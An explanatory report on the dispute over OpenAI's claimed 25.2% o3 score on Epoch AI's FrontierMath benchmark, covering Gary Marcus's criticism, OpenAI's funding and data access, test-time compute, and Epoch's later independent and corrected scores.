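# Gary Marcus's doubts about OpenAI o3's FrontierMath score

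## What did OpenAI claim for o3, and what was its part in the test?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a private test of very hard mathematics problems. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of its problems and solutions. Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University and author of the newsletter *Marcus on AI*, then attacked the way the company had presented o3. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes him in its headline. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when tested by Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath.

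### FrontierMath in late 2024

Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and International Mathematical Olympiad question writers. The problems range from heavy computation in number theory to abstract questions in algebraic geometry and category theory, and a typical one takes a specialist hours or days. Epoch wanted a test this hard because older mathematics tests had stopped being informative, with the best models already scoring above 90% on GSM8K and MATH.

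One of the public sample problems, on Artin's primitive root conjecture, illustrates the style. For a prime p and a whole number a that p does not divide, the "order" of a modulo p is the smallest number of a's that must be multiplied together to leave a remainder of 1 on division by p. *Supplementary Data 2 Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, a journal appendix, opens the problem with this definition. Modulo 7, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 1, so 2 has order 3, while 3 has order 6. Modulo 11, 2 has order 10 and 3 has order 5. The solver has to find, in effect, the share of all primes for which 2 has the larger order, and give its first six decimal digits as a whole number. Counting cases by computer yields the first few digits, but getting the rest requires deriving a formula, which is the hard part.

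A script marks each answer by comparing it with the known solution, which is an exact integer or an object such as a matrix or a symbolic expression. This makes marking easy and objective, but a model earns its point for a correct final answer without having to prove anything. Epoch's reviewers checked that a guess had no more than a 1% chance of being right, and they looked for shortcuts around the mathematics.

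The problems varied in difficulty. Two Fields medallists, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, looked at research-level problems. Tao called the ones he saw "extremely challenging", and Gowers had no idea how to solve his. But about a quarter of the collection was at the level of olympiad or undergraduate questions, about half was at the level of graduate coursework and qualifying examinations, and only the rest resembled early research. A model could therefore in principle score 25% without solving any of the research-level problems.

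Epoch kept all but a handful of the problems secret to guard against contamination, which occurs when the problems, or material made from them, influence a model's development and inflate its score. In the simplest case, the model has seen the answers in training. A developer can also cause contamination less obviously, by running the test repeatedly while building a model and keeping whatever changes raise the score. Secrecy protects against both, as long as the developer doesn't have access to the problems either.

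Epoch first tested six models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, with ample time and a Python environment to run code. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

FrontierMath's answer key was less reliable than an early review suggested. That second review of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, a rate Besiroglu and colleagues compared to those of other major benchmarks. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. All the scores in the o3 dispute come from the uncorrected version. Faulty keys tend to mark right answers wrong, so the errors probably lowered every model's scores.

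### The score and the small print

OpenAI presented o3 on the last day of a twelve-day series of livestreams. That day it only invited safety researchers to apply for early access, so outsiders had no released model on which to check the figures. (This version is the preview o3; the released o3 followed in April 2025.) Mark Chen, who led research at the company, introduced FrontierMath as the toughest mathematical benchmark available and said that every existing model scored under 2%. With o3, he said, "in aggressive test time settings, we're able to get over 25%", according to the transcript of OpenAI's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. He did not say "compute" in that sentence, though he had used the phrase "test time compute" earlier about a competitive programming score. The chart behind him showed o3 at 25.2% and the previous best at 2.0%, figures that The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly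 funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also gives.

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A developer can raise it by letting the model reason at greater length, or by having it attempt the same problem many times and then choosing one answer. The simplest way to choose is a majority vote. If a model gets a problem right on one attempt in five, a single attempt will usually fail, but 64 attempts will produce about 13 correct answers. If the other 51 are scattered over many different wrong numbers, the correct answer easily wins the vote. FrontierMath suits this method because its answers are large and specific, so two careless errors seldom produce the same number. A wrong answer will still win if the model repeats it more often than it gives the right one. Voting is legitimate because it ends in one submission,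 unlike the common practice of counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which requires someone who already knows the answer to pick it out.

Testing o3 can take a very large amount of compute. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reported results for another test in the same livestream, a set of visual puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% on the same puzzles with 1,024 samples per task, which used about 172 times as much compute. The 6-sample run cost $2,680 at retail prices. In the livestream, OpenAI didn't give the number of samples or the cost for FrontierMath.

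The announcement showed the FrontierMath result as a bar in two shades. The lighter part reached 25.2%, and the darker part, which had no label, reached around 7 or 8%, judging by eye. None of the presenters explained the difference. OpenAI had used the same design for its earlier model o1. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) pointed out that the caption there defined solid bars as accuracy on a single attempt and shaded bars as the result of a majority vote over 64 attempts. A video commentary from the night of the announcement, *o3*, interpreted the FrontierMath bar the same way. This interpretation is very likely broadly right, though the number of votes may have been different.

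Epoch had let the earlier models on the chart experiment and iterate, but its announcement describes no voting over many attempts. The closest like-for-like comparison is therefore 2% for those models against 7 or 8% for o3, which is still more than a threefold improvement in a few months. The twelvefold improvement in the headline combined a better model with a much more expensive way of running it, which Chen indicated to listeners only with the phrase "aggressive test time settings".

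### Who paid for the problems and who could see them

Chen described the test as Epoch AI's, and nobody on the livestream mentioned that OpenAI had paid for it. The first public sign of this came the same day, when Epoch released the fifth version of its technical paper with a new line: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from the acknowledgment that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

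The matter drew little attention for about a month. Then a contractor for Epoch complained on the internet forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of the link to OpenAI, as Meyer reported. They had signed non-disclosure agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to the contractor's account in The Decoder, most believed that only Epoch would use their work. The post also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had both the problems and the answers and used them for validation, or checking its models. Epoch confirmed OpenAI's access within days. OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development.

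Carina Hong, a mathematics doctoral student at Stanford, relayed similar complaints from contributors who had not known that OpenAI would have access that its competitors lacked. But one contributor, in the discussion of *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, wrote that anyone reading between the lines could tell from the beginning that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. The sponsor's identity mattered to the decision to take part. The same mathematician judged that the project struck a less favourable balance between safety and AI capabilities than their other research did, and drafted an email withdrawing from it but never sent it.

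Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post. He wrote that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Until around o3's launch, Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing that OpenAI was the funder and could see much of the data. He confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions, and said Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on them.

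Epoch AI published a fuller statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, in late January 2025. It said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that formed the core of the test. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them, and for those 50 it would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch had asked for permission to name its sponsor before the November announcement, but got it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

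The statement was more critical of Epoch than Besiroglu's apology had been on one point. Epoch and OpenAI had both agreed by contract to keep OpenAI's name secret, but the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch alone was responsible for telling only some of them.

The terms favoured OpenAI over its competitors, who could not study the problems, but they did not by themselves make the 25.2% score false. A company that owns a test can still run it honestly, and it needs the answers to mark its own model. But the published terms do not restrict training on the problems. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI agreed verbally not to do so. Even if OpenAI kept that agreement, it did not rule out using scores on the problems to choose between versions of a model.

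The real safeguard was to be the holdout set, 50 problems whose solutions Epoch would keep from OpenAI. Epoch's staff gave different impressions of whether the set was ready. Besiroglu wrote that it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", but at about the same time Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* reprints his comments. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was legitimate and saw no incentive for the company to lie, but added, "We haven't yet independently verified their 25% claim." He said Epoch would pick the holdout problems at random from a larger batch of new ones and test o3 before OpenAI had any exposure to them, a procedure he called "airtight".

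Glazer's version was accurate. In its later clarification, Epoch AI also said that the 50-problem set was still being finalised. OpenAI was therefore the only organisation that had measured the preview o3 on FrontierMath when it put 25.2% on its chart, and that remained true for at least a month.

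## What did Marcus say, and did he predict a lower score?

Marcus does not appear to have predicted what o3 would score on FrontierMath in tests outside OpenAI. Between December 2024 and April 2025 he criticised how OpenAI presented the model, advised readers to distrust demonstrations, and published forecasts about AI, a few of them about o3. None of those forecasts included a FrontierMath score. He may have posted one on X, which is harder to search than his newsletter, but he did not cite one in late April 2025, when he was attacking the December results and an accurate prediction would have helped his case.

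### December 2024: an impressive result and an untested model

Marcus first reacted to the score on 21 December, the day after the livestream. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, he called o3's results on tests including FrontierMath "truly impressive". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) He did not question the 25% figure. OpenAI's funding of the test was not yet widely known.

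He complained instead about what OpenAI had left out. The company had chosen which results to show, and the public could not try the model. The only outsider who had tested it was arguably François Chollet, who created the visual puzzles also shown in the livestream. Marcus recalled earlier OpenAI demonstrations that had led to nothing the public could use, including one of a Rubik's Cube in 2019 and one of an AI tutor in May 2024. His advice was that "we shouldn't take demos seriously" until companies release their products and outsiders examine them. Unlike those earlier projects, o3 was released, within four months. But his advice doesn't depend on those examples, since outsiders can't check a score without access to the model.

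Marcus also suspected that o3 would do well where developers could use data augmentation and be unreliable elsewhere. In data augmentation, a developer generates many problems similar to known ones and trains the model on them. This works well in mathematics because a program can often change the numbers in a problem and compute the new answer. Nobody can mass-produce correct answers to open-ended questions this way. OpenAI had shown almost nothing except mathematics, programming and puzzles, which all suit the technique. Marcus had no direct evidence for his theory, because OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained o3 on. He also made a weaker argument, that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it were good at most things.

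In the post, Marcus wagered that o3 would at best be reliable "for some kinds of problems, and not others". He had also made three predictions shortly before the livestream. Judging by his later comments, he had expected that people would be amazed, that they would not get to explore the model themselves, and that the evidence would come from a narrow range of tasks. All of this concerns the breadth of o3's abilities and is as consistent with a FrontierMath score of 25% as with one of 10%. If anything, his theory led him to expect good results in mathematics.

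The next day he turned to ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. In his *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus objected that an average listener might think o3 had taken the test without prior training on it, as a person would, when OpenAI had trained it on what he believed were hundreds of the public example puzzles. He accepted that the rules allowed this, but he wanted to see a score for the model without that training, and Chollet agreed publicly that this would have been the best thing to present. Marcus also complained that graphs by OpenAI and Chollet made the advance look bigger than it was by omitting a result from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT, which fell about halfway between o3 and OpenAI's earlier model o1. He repeated that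 nobody would know how important o3 was until outsiders had examined it closely.

Marcus could have made a similar complaint about the unequal compute behind the scores on the FrontierMath chart, but he did not. He did object to the cost of running o3, citing one estimate of $1,000 per call, but there he questioned whether the model made economic sense.

### January 2025: the asterisk and the Davos interview

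On 1 January 2025 Marcus reviewed his predictions for 2024 and judged that all seven in his main set had been about right, with "a possible asterisk" on o3. He had predicted that AI companies would struggle to get far beyond the level of GPT-4, and he conceded that o3 might count against his record if it was as good as OpenAI reported. He was reserving judgment because OpenAI had not released the model or opened it to broad scrutiny.

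He then made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. He predicted with high confidence that, by the end of 2025, no single AI system would solve more than four of the difficult tasks listed in his recent bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He expected o3 to be quite expensive and predicted with medium confidence that few companies would adopt it widely. He gave no figure for FrontierMath.

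Marcus became harsher once OpenAI's funding and access became widely known. On 20 January, in Davos, he told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective. Meyer reported that he also said OpenAI had "deliberately structured" the presentation to make o3 seem closer to AGI than it was. This went well beyond his December criticism because it accused OpenAI of misleading people on purpose. The unlabelled bar and the unnamed sponsor did give viewers too favourable a picture, but nothing in the remarks Meyer printed shows that anyone at OpenAI planned this.

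Marcus wanted OpenAI to disclose its business arrangements with Epoch and the extent of any competitive advantage it had gained. He also asked to what extent the company had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material and used data augmentation on it. Epoch published the main business terms later that month, but only OpenAI could answer the questions about training.

The question about augmentation was a good one, because the technique could raise a score even if the model never trained on a FrontierMath problem. The sample problem about Artin's conjecture, for instance, requires a formula for the share of primes with a certain property. A developer who had read it could generate thousands of problems that need similar formulas and train a model on those. It is unclear whether OpenAI's verbal agreement with Epoch would have ruled this out.

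Marcus's objections in Davos were all about how OpenAI had obtained its score. He did not say that the figure was false or suggest what the right one might be. He concluded, "If they are not transparent, we should not take them seriously."

On the same day, Marcus published a short post arguing that AGI was not imminent. His post doesn't mention FrontierMath, but a reader's comment below it discusses OpenAI's funding of the test and the possibility that OpenAI had trained on the problems. In March, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero". He cited a study in which OpenAI's o1-mini failed to multiply long numbers reliably, but again made no forecast about FrontierMath.

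### April 2025: fresh problems and the "dirty" demo

In April, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, discussed new evidence in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (Davis and Marcus, 2025). It came from the USA Math Olympiad, a contest for the country's best high-school mathematicians. Researchers had given that year's problems to six models, including o3-mini and o1-pro, within hours of the contest's end on 20 March, so there was almost no chance that the solutions had leaked into training data. Experts marked the models' proofs, and no model scored above 5%.

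The models' confidence troubled Davis and Marcus more than the low scores did. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but these models consistently claimed success and produced proofs with large gaps or outright errors. The AI researcher Lucas Nestler accused the team of faking its results and posted a proof that he attributed to o3, but Davis and Marcus found that it was also invalid. They took a response from Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, more seriously, and conceded that better prompts often improve a model's reasoning. But they wanted evidence that better prompts would help here, and noted that nobody has to tell human contestants to think hard.

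The Olympiad result is a poor guide to how o3 should do on FrontierMath. The team had not tested o3, which OpenAI had yet to release. The Olympiad also requires proofs, which FrontierMath does not, so a model that reasons loosely but often gets the right number could fail the Olympiad and do respectably on FrontierMath. The low scores also didn't last long, as Google's Deep Think had performed impressively on the same contest by May. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* describes this as unsurprising to its author, who had judged in March that models like o3-mini already had much of what they needed and that minor improvements would probably be enough.

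Two days after the Olympiad post, Marcus mentioned "dodgy circumstances" around o3 and FrontierMath in *Deep Learning, Deep Scandal*, which was mainly about a rumour that Meta had manipulated the test results of its Llama 4 model. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, and the economist Tyler Cowen promptly called it AGI. Marcus replied the next day in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* that o3 was much better on some problems than on others, as he had predicted. He cited a test in which it got only about 87% of simple additions right. He was entitled to claim this prediction, but it was a fairly safe one, since every earlier language model had been uneven in the same way.

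On 18 April Epoch published its own result for the released o3, about 10%. Five days later Marcus published *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, which did not mention Epoch's result. He built his case mainly on ARC-AGI, because the organisers of that test could not reproduce the December score with the released models. He called the FrontierMath result "fishy" because OpenAI had not acknowledged its privileged access to the data, and he added, from memory, that it had not disclosed its funding of the benchmark either. The only independent FrontierMath score he cited was for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 11% in Epoch's test and 32% in OpenAI's. It is odd that he left out Epoch's score for o3, because it was the most direct evidence on the claim he was attacking, but he may not have seen it.

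Marcus also remembered his first reaction as harsher than it had been. He wrote that the livestream had made him "sick to my stomach" and that he had said so at the time. He had criticised the ARC-AGI presentation within two days, but he had also called the FrontierMath advance impressive. By April, he thought that "we don't really know how good o3 is or isn't".

### A forecast that could be scored

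Marcus's advice to wait for outside tests differs from a forecast because no test result can prove it wrong. It would have been just as sensible if Epoch had measured 25% in April. His questions in Davos about whether OpenAI had trained on the test may suggest that he suspected an inflated result, but that suspicion doesn't necessarily imply a lower figure from Epoch. If OpenAI had trained o3 on FrontierMath problems, the model would have kept its advantage when Epoch ran it on the same problems, and the drop would have appeared on problems that OpenAI had never seen.

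The darker part of OpenAI's bar, visible on the day of the announcement at about 7 or 8%, was a better reason to expect a lower score. Anyone who expected Epoch to give the released model a single attempt at each problem could have predicted a score of around 10%. Marcus did not discuss the bar's two shades in his December posts.

At the end of his New Year predictions, however, he recommended a survey that asked for exact numbers, run by AI Digest, a website about AI trends. According to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. One question asked for the best FrontierMath score that any AI system would achieve by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and its score already exceeded the median forecast up to that point. The organisers listed the score as 24%, with an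 asterisk because they were uncertain about the cost. The final median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The survey did not test anyone's view of o3 in particular, and its starting figure came from OpenAI but its final one from Epoch, whose scores are often lower. Still, everyone who answered gave a number for a fixed date and could later check how far off they were. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, had registered her answers a week before the o3 livestream. She later found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also predicted about $17 billion in annualised revenue for three leading AI companies, which reached about $30.5 billion.

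Marcus reacted to a later mathematics result much as he had first reacted to o3. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The next day, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism. He pointed out that outsiders did not know how OpenAI had trained the model or how many of its attempts had failed, so "we have a numerator but not a denominator".

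## What did Epoch AI find when it tested the released models?

Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. It later tested the model again on a corrected version of FrontierMath, allowing it more reasoning, and measured 33%. The second result makes the first a poorer guide to the model's ability, though the two do not contradict each other.

### How Epoch runs the test

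Epoch gives a model one problem at a time, with a long prompt that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* prints in full. The model can reason at length and run Python programs, each for up to 30 seconds. Variables are not saved from one program to the next. The model then submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns the answer. For the sample problem on Artin's conjecture, a model might derive a formula, check it against small primes in Python, and submit a function that computes the six digits. This function also has only 30 seconds to run, so a model cannot submit a search that would take longer.

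Epoch limits the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can read and write on each problem. The limit is now 1,000,000 tokens, and a model that reaches 660,000 has to submit an answer in its next message. The tokens it reads include the output of its own programs.

The limit was much lower when Epoch first tested o3. According to its changelog, Epoch raised the limit tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models were running out of tokens increasingly often. The limit in April 2025 was therefore 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 English words. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the same figure for Epoch's tests of o3 and o4-mini.

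Epoch usually scores a model on a single run through the private problems, of which the original Tiers 1–3 had 290, so the score depends partly on luck. If a model gets a share p of n problems right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 10% on 290 problems, that is 1.8 percentage points, and Epoch gives ±2 points for a Gemini model with the same score. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a model that scores 10% might have a true rate between about 6.5% and 13.5%.

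### The scores of early 2025

OpenAI released o3-mini, the first model in the o3 family that outsiders could test, on 31 January 2025. OpenAI reported a score of 32% on FrontierMath, using a Python tool and the model's high setting, which makes it reason for longer. OpenAI also reported 20% when the model had eight tries, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch got 11% with the same setting, as Glazer confirmed in a comment on LessWrong, and Epoch's procedure also includes Python.

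Glazer had taken OpenAI's December figure seriously. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, he said the day after the livestream that he was shocked and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He was more cautious after the o3-mini test, writing that Epoch did not know what OpenAI's higher scores meant and that he was "pretty sure there is no publicly accessible way" to get those scores from o3-mini.

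Epoch's April score for o3 corresponds to roughly 29 of the 290 problems. Megan Crouse of TechRepublic reported that o4-mini, a small model OpenAI released on the same day as o3, scored higher, between 15% and 19%. That range suggests a score of 17% with a standard error of 2 points.

Crouse's ranking also put o3-mini ahead of o3, but their scores of 11% and 10% differ by only about three problems, so the order could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for o4-mini's lead, and it cannot explain why o3 scored 15 points below OpenAI's figure, a gap of more than eight standard errors.

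Crouse's report does not give the reasoning setting behind o3's 10% score. OpenAI offers o3 and o4-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) lists Epoch's data for both models at all three. If the 10% did not come from the high setting, o3 might have scored better with more reasoning.

### The first score above 25.2%

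On 17 July 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate its own computer, and reported that it scored 27.4% on FrontierMath. Anyone with a paid subscription could soon use it. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and Epoch only graded the answers. The agent had a browser, a terminal and up to 128,000 tokens per answer. The score was an average over 16 attempts at each problem, so unlike a majority vote, it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.

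For comparison, OpenAI's July post used Epoch's scores for o3 and o4-mini instead of OpenAI's own measurement of o3. Epoch had both run and graded these tests, without a browser or terminal and with the 100,000-token limit. OpenAI wrote that the agent beat both models "by a wide margin". That description would have been odd if OpenAI had used the 25.2% it announced for o3 in December, since the agent scored 27.4%.

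Epoch's own testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, first gave a score of 25%, very close to the December figure of 25.2%. On 290 problems, 25% means 72 or 73 correct answers and 25.2% means 73, so GPT-5 at best matched the December result.

Epoch AI appears to have first published a higher score from its own testing on 9 October 2025, when *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported 29%. Deep Think is a mode of Google's Gemini that uses a large amount of compute for each answer. Google commissioned the evaluation, but Epoch kept editorial control. Google offered no way for Epoch's software to call the model, so four evaluators entered the problems by hand in the Gemini app over several days. Deep Think could search the web as well as run code, which gave it an advantage over models in Epoch's usual scaffold.

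The evaluators also gave Deep Think credit for right answers when it left out the Python function they had asked for or wrote one that would not run. This added eight correct answers, or about 3 percentage points, to its result on Tiers 1–3. A strict count would have given it about 26%, only a few problems above 25.2%.

GPT-5 passed the mark under Epoch's standard procedure, but Epoch discovered this late because a bug had run the model at its medium setting instead of high. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), published eight days after the Deep Think report, gave a corrected score of 27% at the high setting. Epoch had also tried the medium setting with a token limit ten times higher, and the score rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5 had exceeded the old limit on 3% of the problems and never reached the new one.

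Both models became available to the public in August 2025, about eight months after the December livestream. In Epoch's testing, they scored higher than OpenAI's figure for the preview o3, although Epoch's published scores did not show this until October.

### The correction of June 2026

All these scores came from a test with far more errors than Epoch AI realised. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review found errors in 42%, Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 problems and removed 5, which left 295.

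Repairing faulty problems raised every model's score, as one would expect, but the ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Of the original 300 problems, 172 (57%) needed no correction. If models scored only on these, and the repaired problems are about as hard as the rest, each model's score should have risen by a factor of roughly 1.75 after the corrections. Epoch's later results come from its model pages for *o3*, *o3-mini*, *o4-mini* and *GPT-5*.

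| Model | Original test, 2025 | Expected from the correction alone | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| o3 | about 10% | 17% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 15–19% | 26–33% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 25–29% | 44–51% | 55% |

The ranges for GPT-5 cover its different reasoning settings and token limits. The calculation matches o3-mini exactly, partly by luck, and comes fairly close for o4-mini and GPT-5. It is far off for o3, whose score more than tripled.

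Something besides the errors must therefore have lowered o3's score in April 2025. The token limit may be one cause, since Epoch ran the corrected test with 1,000,000 tokens per problem instead of 100,000. The reasoning setting may be another, if Epoch used a higher one the second time. Running o3 on the original problems with the larger limit would help separate these causes, but that run may never have happened. When Epoch raised the limit in November 2025, it re-ran "a selection of recent, high-performing models", and its changelog does not name o3, which was seven months old by then.

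The 10% score accurately reflected o3's performance under Epoch's conditions but underestimated what the model could do. The April ranking of the models was also misleading. On the corrected test, o3 scores far higher than o3-mini, and o4-mini's lead over o3 has shrunk to three points, which could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI tested the preview o3 on the uncorrected problems, so the score it claimed in December needs adjusting too before it can be compared with the 33%. By the same rough calculation, 25.2% on the original test corresponds to about 44% on the corrected one. The released model would still be behind, but with about three quarters of the preview's score instead of the two fifths in the April result. This estimate is shaky because it assumes that errors were as common in the problems OpenAI used as in the whole collection.

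The errors also change how to interpret an apparent ceiling that Epoch found in October 2025. Across 127 runs by various models, including 32 by GPT-5, Epoch found that 165 of 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. GPT-5 gained less and less from repeated attempts. Epoch gave it 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had failed in all 32 runs, and it solved none of them. Epoch estimated that the models available then would never exceed 70%, regardless of the number of attempts, and that about 20% of FrontierMath was probably beyond them even after allowing for errors.

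But 57% is also almost exactly the share of problems that turned out to need no correction. Some of the solved problems may have been faulty, so the match doesn't prove that the models solved every sound one. Still, the models of 2025 were probably much closer to solving all the sound problems than Epoch thought, and many of the problems that seemed too hard for them were faulty.

### Scores since then

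On the original test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Only about 57% of the problems were free of errors, which left little room for higher scores.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected test when Epoch released it in June 2026, scoring 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the harder set of research-level problems. GPT-5, less than a year older, scores 22% on Tier 4. The best Tier 4 score on Epoch's site is now 100%, so at least one model has answered all 41 private problems correctly.

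OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in September 2026 on an index that Epoch calculates from several mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. That month, Epoch launched FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that mathematicians had not solved as of August. AI systems have to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. Epoch wrote the statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

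## Why was the independent score lower, and did OpenAI's access matter?

The gap between 25.2% and 10% probably came mostly from test-time compute. OpenAI seems to have let the preview o3 use far more compute on each problem than the released o3 could in Epoch's test. The two versions were also different models, and OpenAI may have used a different set of problems, but these differences probably mattered less. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's access to the problems inflated the December score, though nobody outside the company can rule it out.

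Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests and could only guess why its own score was lower. It suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different subset of the problems. The November 2024 version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch used the 290 private problems of the February 2025 version.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, as a rough calculation shows. On 180 problems, 25.2% is about 45 correct answers, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, against 1.8 points for Epoch's result. The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points, so the gap of 15.2 points is about four standard errors. (It was more than eight when only the uncertainty in Epoch's score counted.)

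### A different model

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested both the preview and released versions of o3. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed they were different models. OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and products, and it offered less test-time compute than the preview. ARC Prize wrote on X, as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*: "All released o3 compute tiers are smaller than the version we [benchmarked]." The tiers are the low, medium and high reasoning settings.

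OpenAI gave a similar account. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said in a livestream that the company had optimised the released o3 for faster answers and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* gives the usual wait as under a minute, a short time for problems that take specialists hours or days.

The released o3 also did worse than the preview on ARC-AGI. The preview scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with much more. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, and at high it answered too few puzzles for ARC Prize to rank it. ARC Prize tested both versions, so a score can fall this far even when the developer doesn't do the scoring. The comparison is flawed, however, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and said it had not directly trained the released model on it.

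The change from the preview to the released o3 may not have mattered much on FrontierMath. If the darker part of OpenAI's December bar, at about 7 or 8%, was the preview's score on a single attempt, the released o3 did at least as well in Epoch's test as the preview had done without extra compute. Most of the gap would then be between the dark and light parts of OpenAI's own bar. BusinessGhana also treats the lower December figure as matching Epoch's result.

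### More compute and a stronger scaffold

Glazer noticed that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two very different FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's scores, 11% for o3-mini and later about 10% for o3, were close to the lower figures. Glazer could only guess that the higher ones came from some combination of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting.

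He did, however, have the reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working on a problem) from the o3-mini run in which OpenAI reported 32%. Glazer described them as extremely long. The model used the length to challenge its own reasoning, and it was fairly good at catching errors and backtracking until it settled on a solution. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* originally predicted that longer reasoning would send the model in circles, but now includes a correction based on Glazer's description.

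OpenAI said that o3-mini got its 32% on the first attempt, so longer reasoning within one attempt may have accounted for much of that model's higher score, without any voting. The traces come from o3-mini, not o3, but the two models belong to the same family and OpenAI's scores for them had the same odd split.

Outsiders could not get this effect by raising o3-mini's token limit. When Epoch retested the model on the corrected problems with a limit ten times higher, its score rose by about as much as expected from the corrections alone. The limit is only a maximum, and the released model apparently did not use the extra tokens.

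A developer can also use compute for repeated attempts. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how many problems two later OpenAI systems solved at least once as the number of attempts grew.

| Attempts at each problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not tested |

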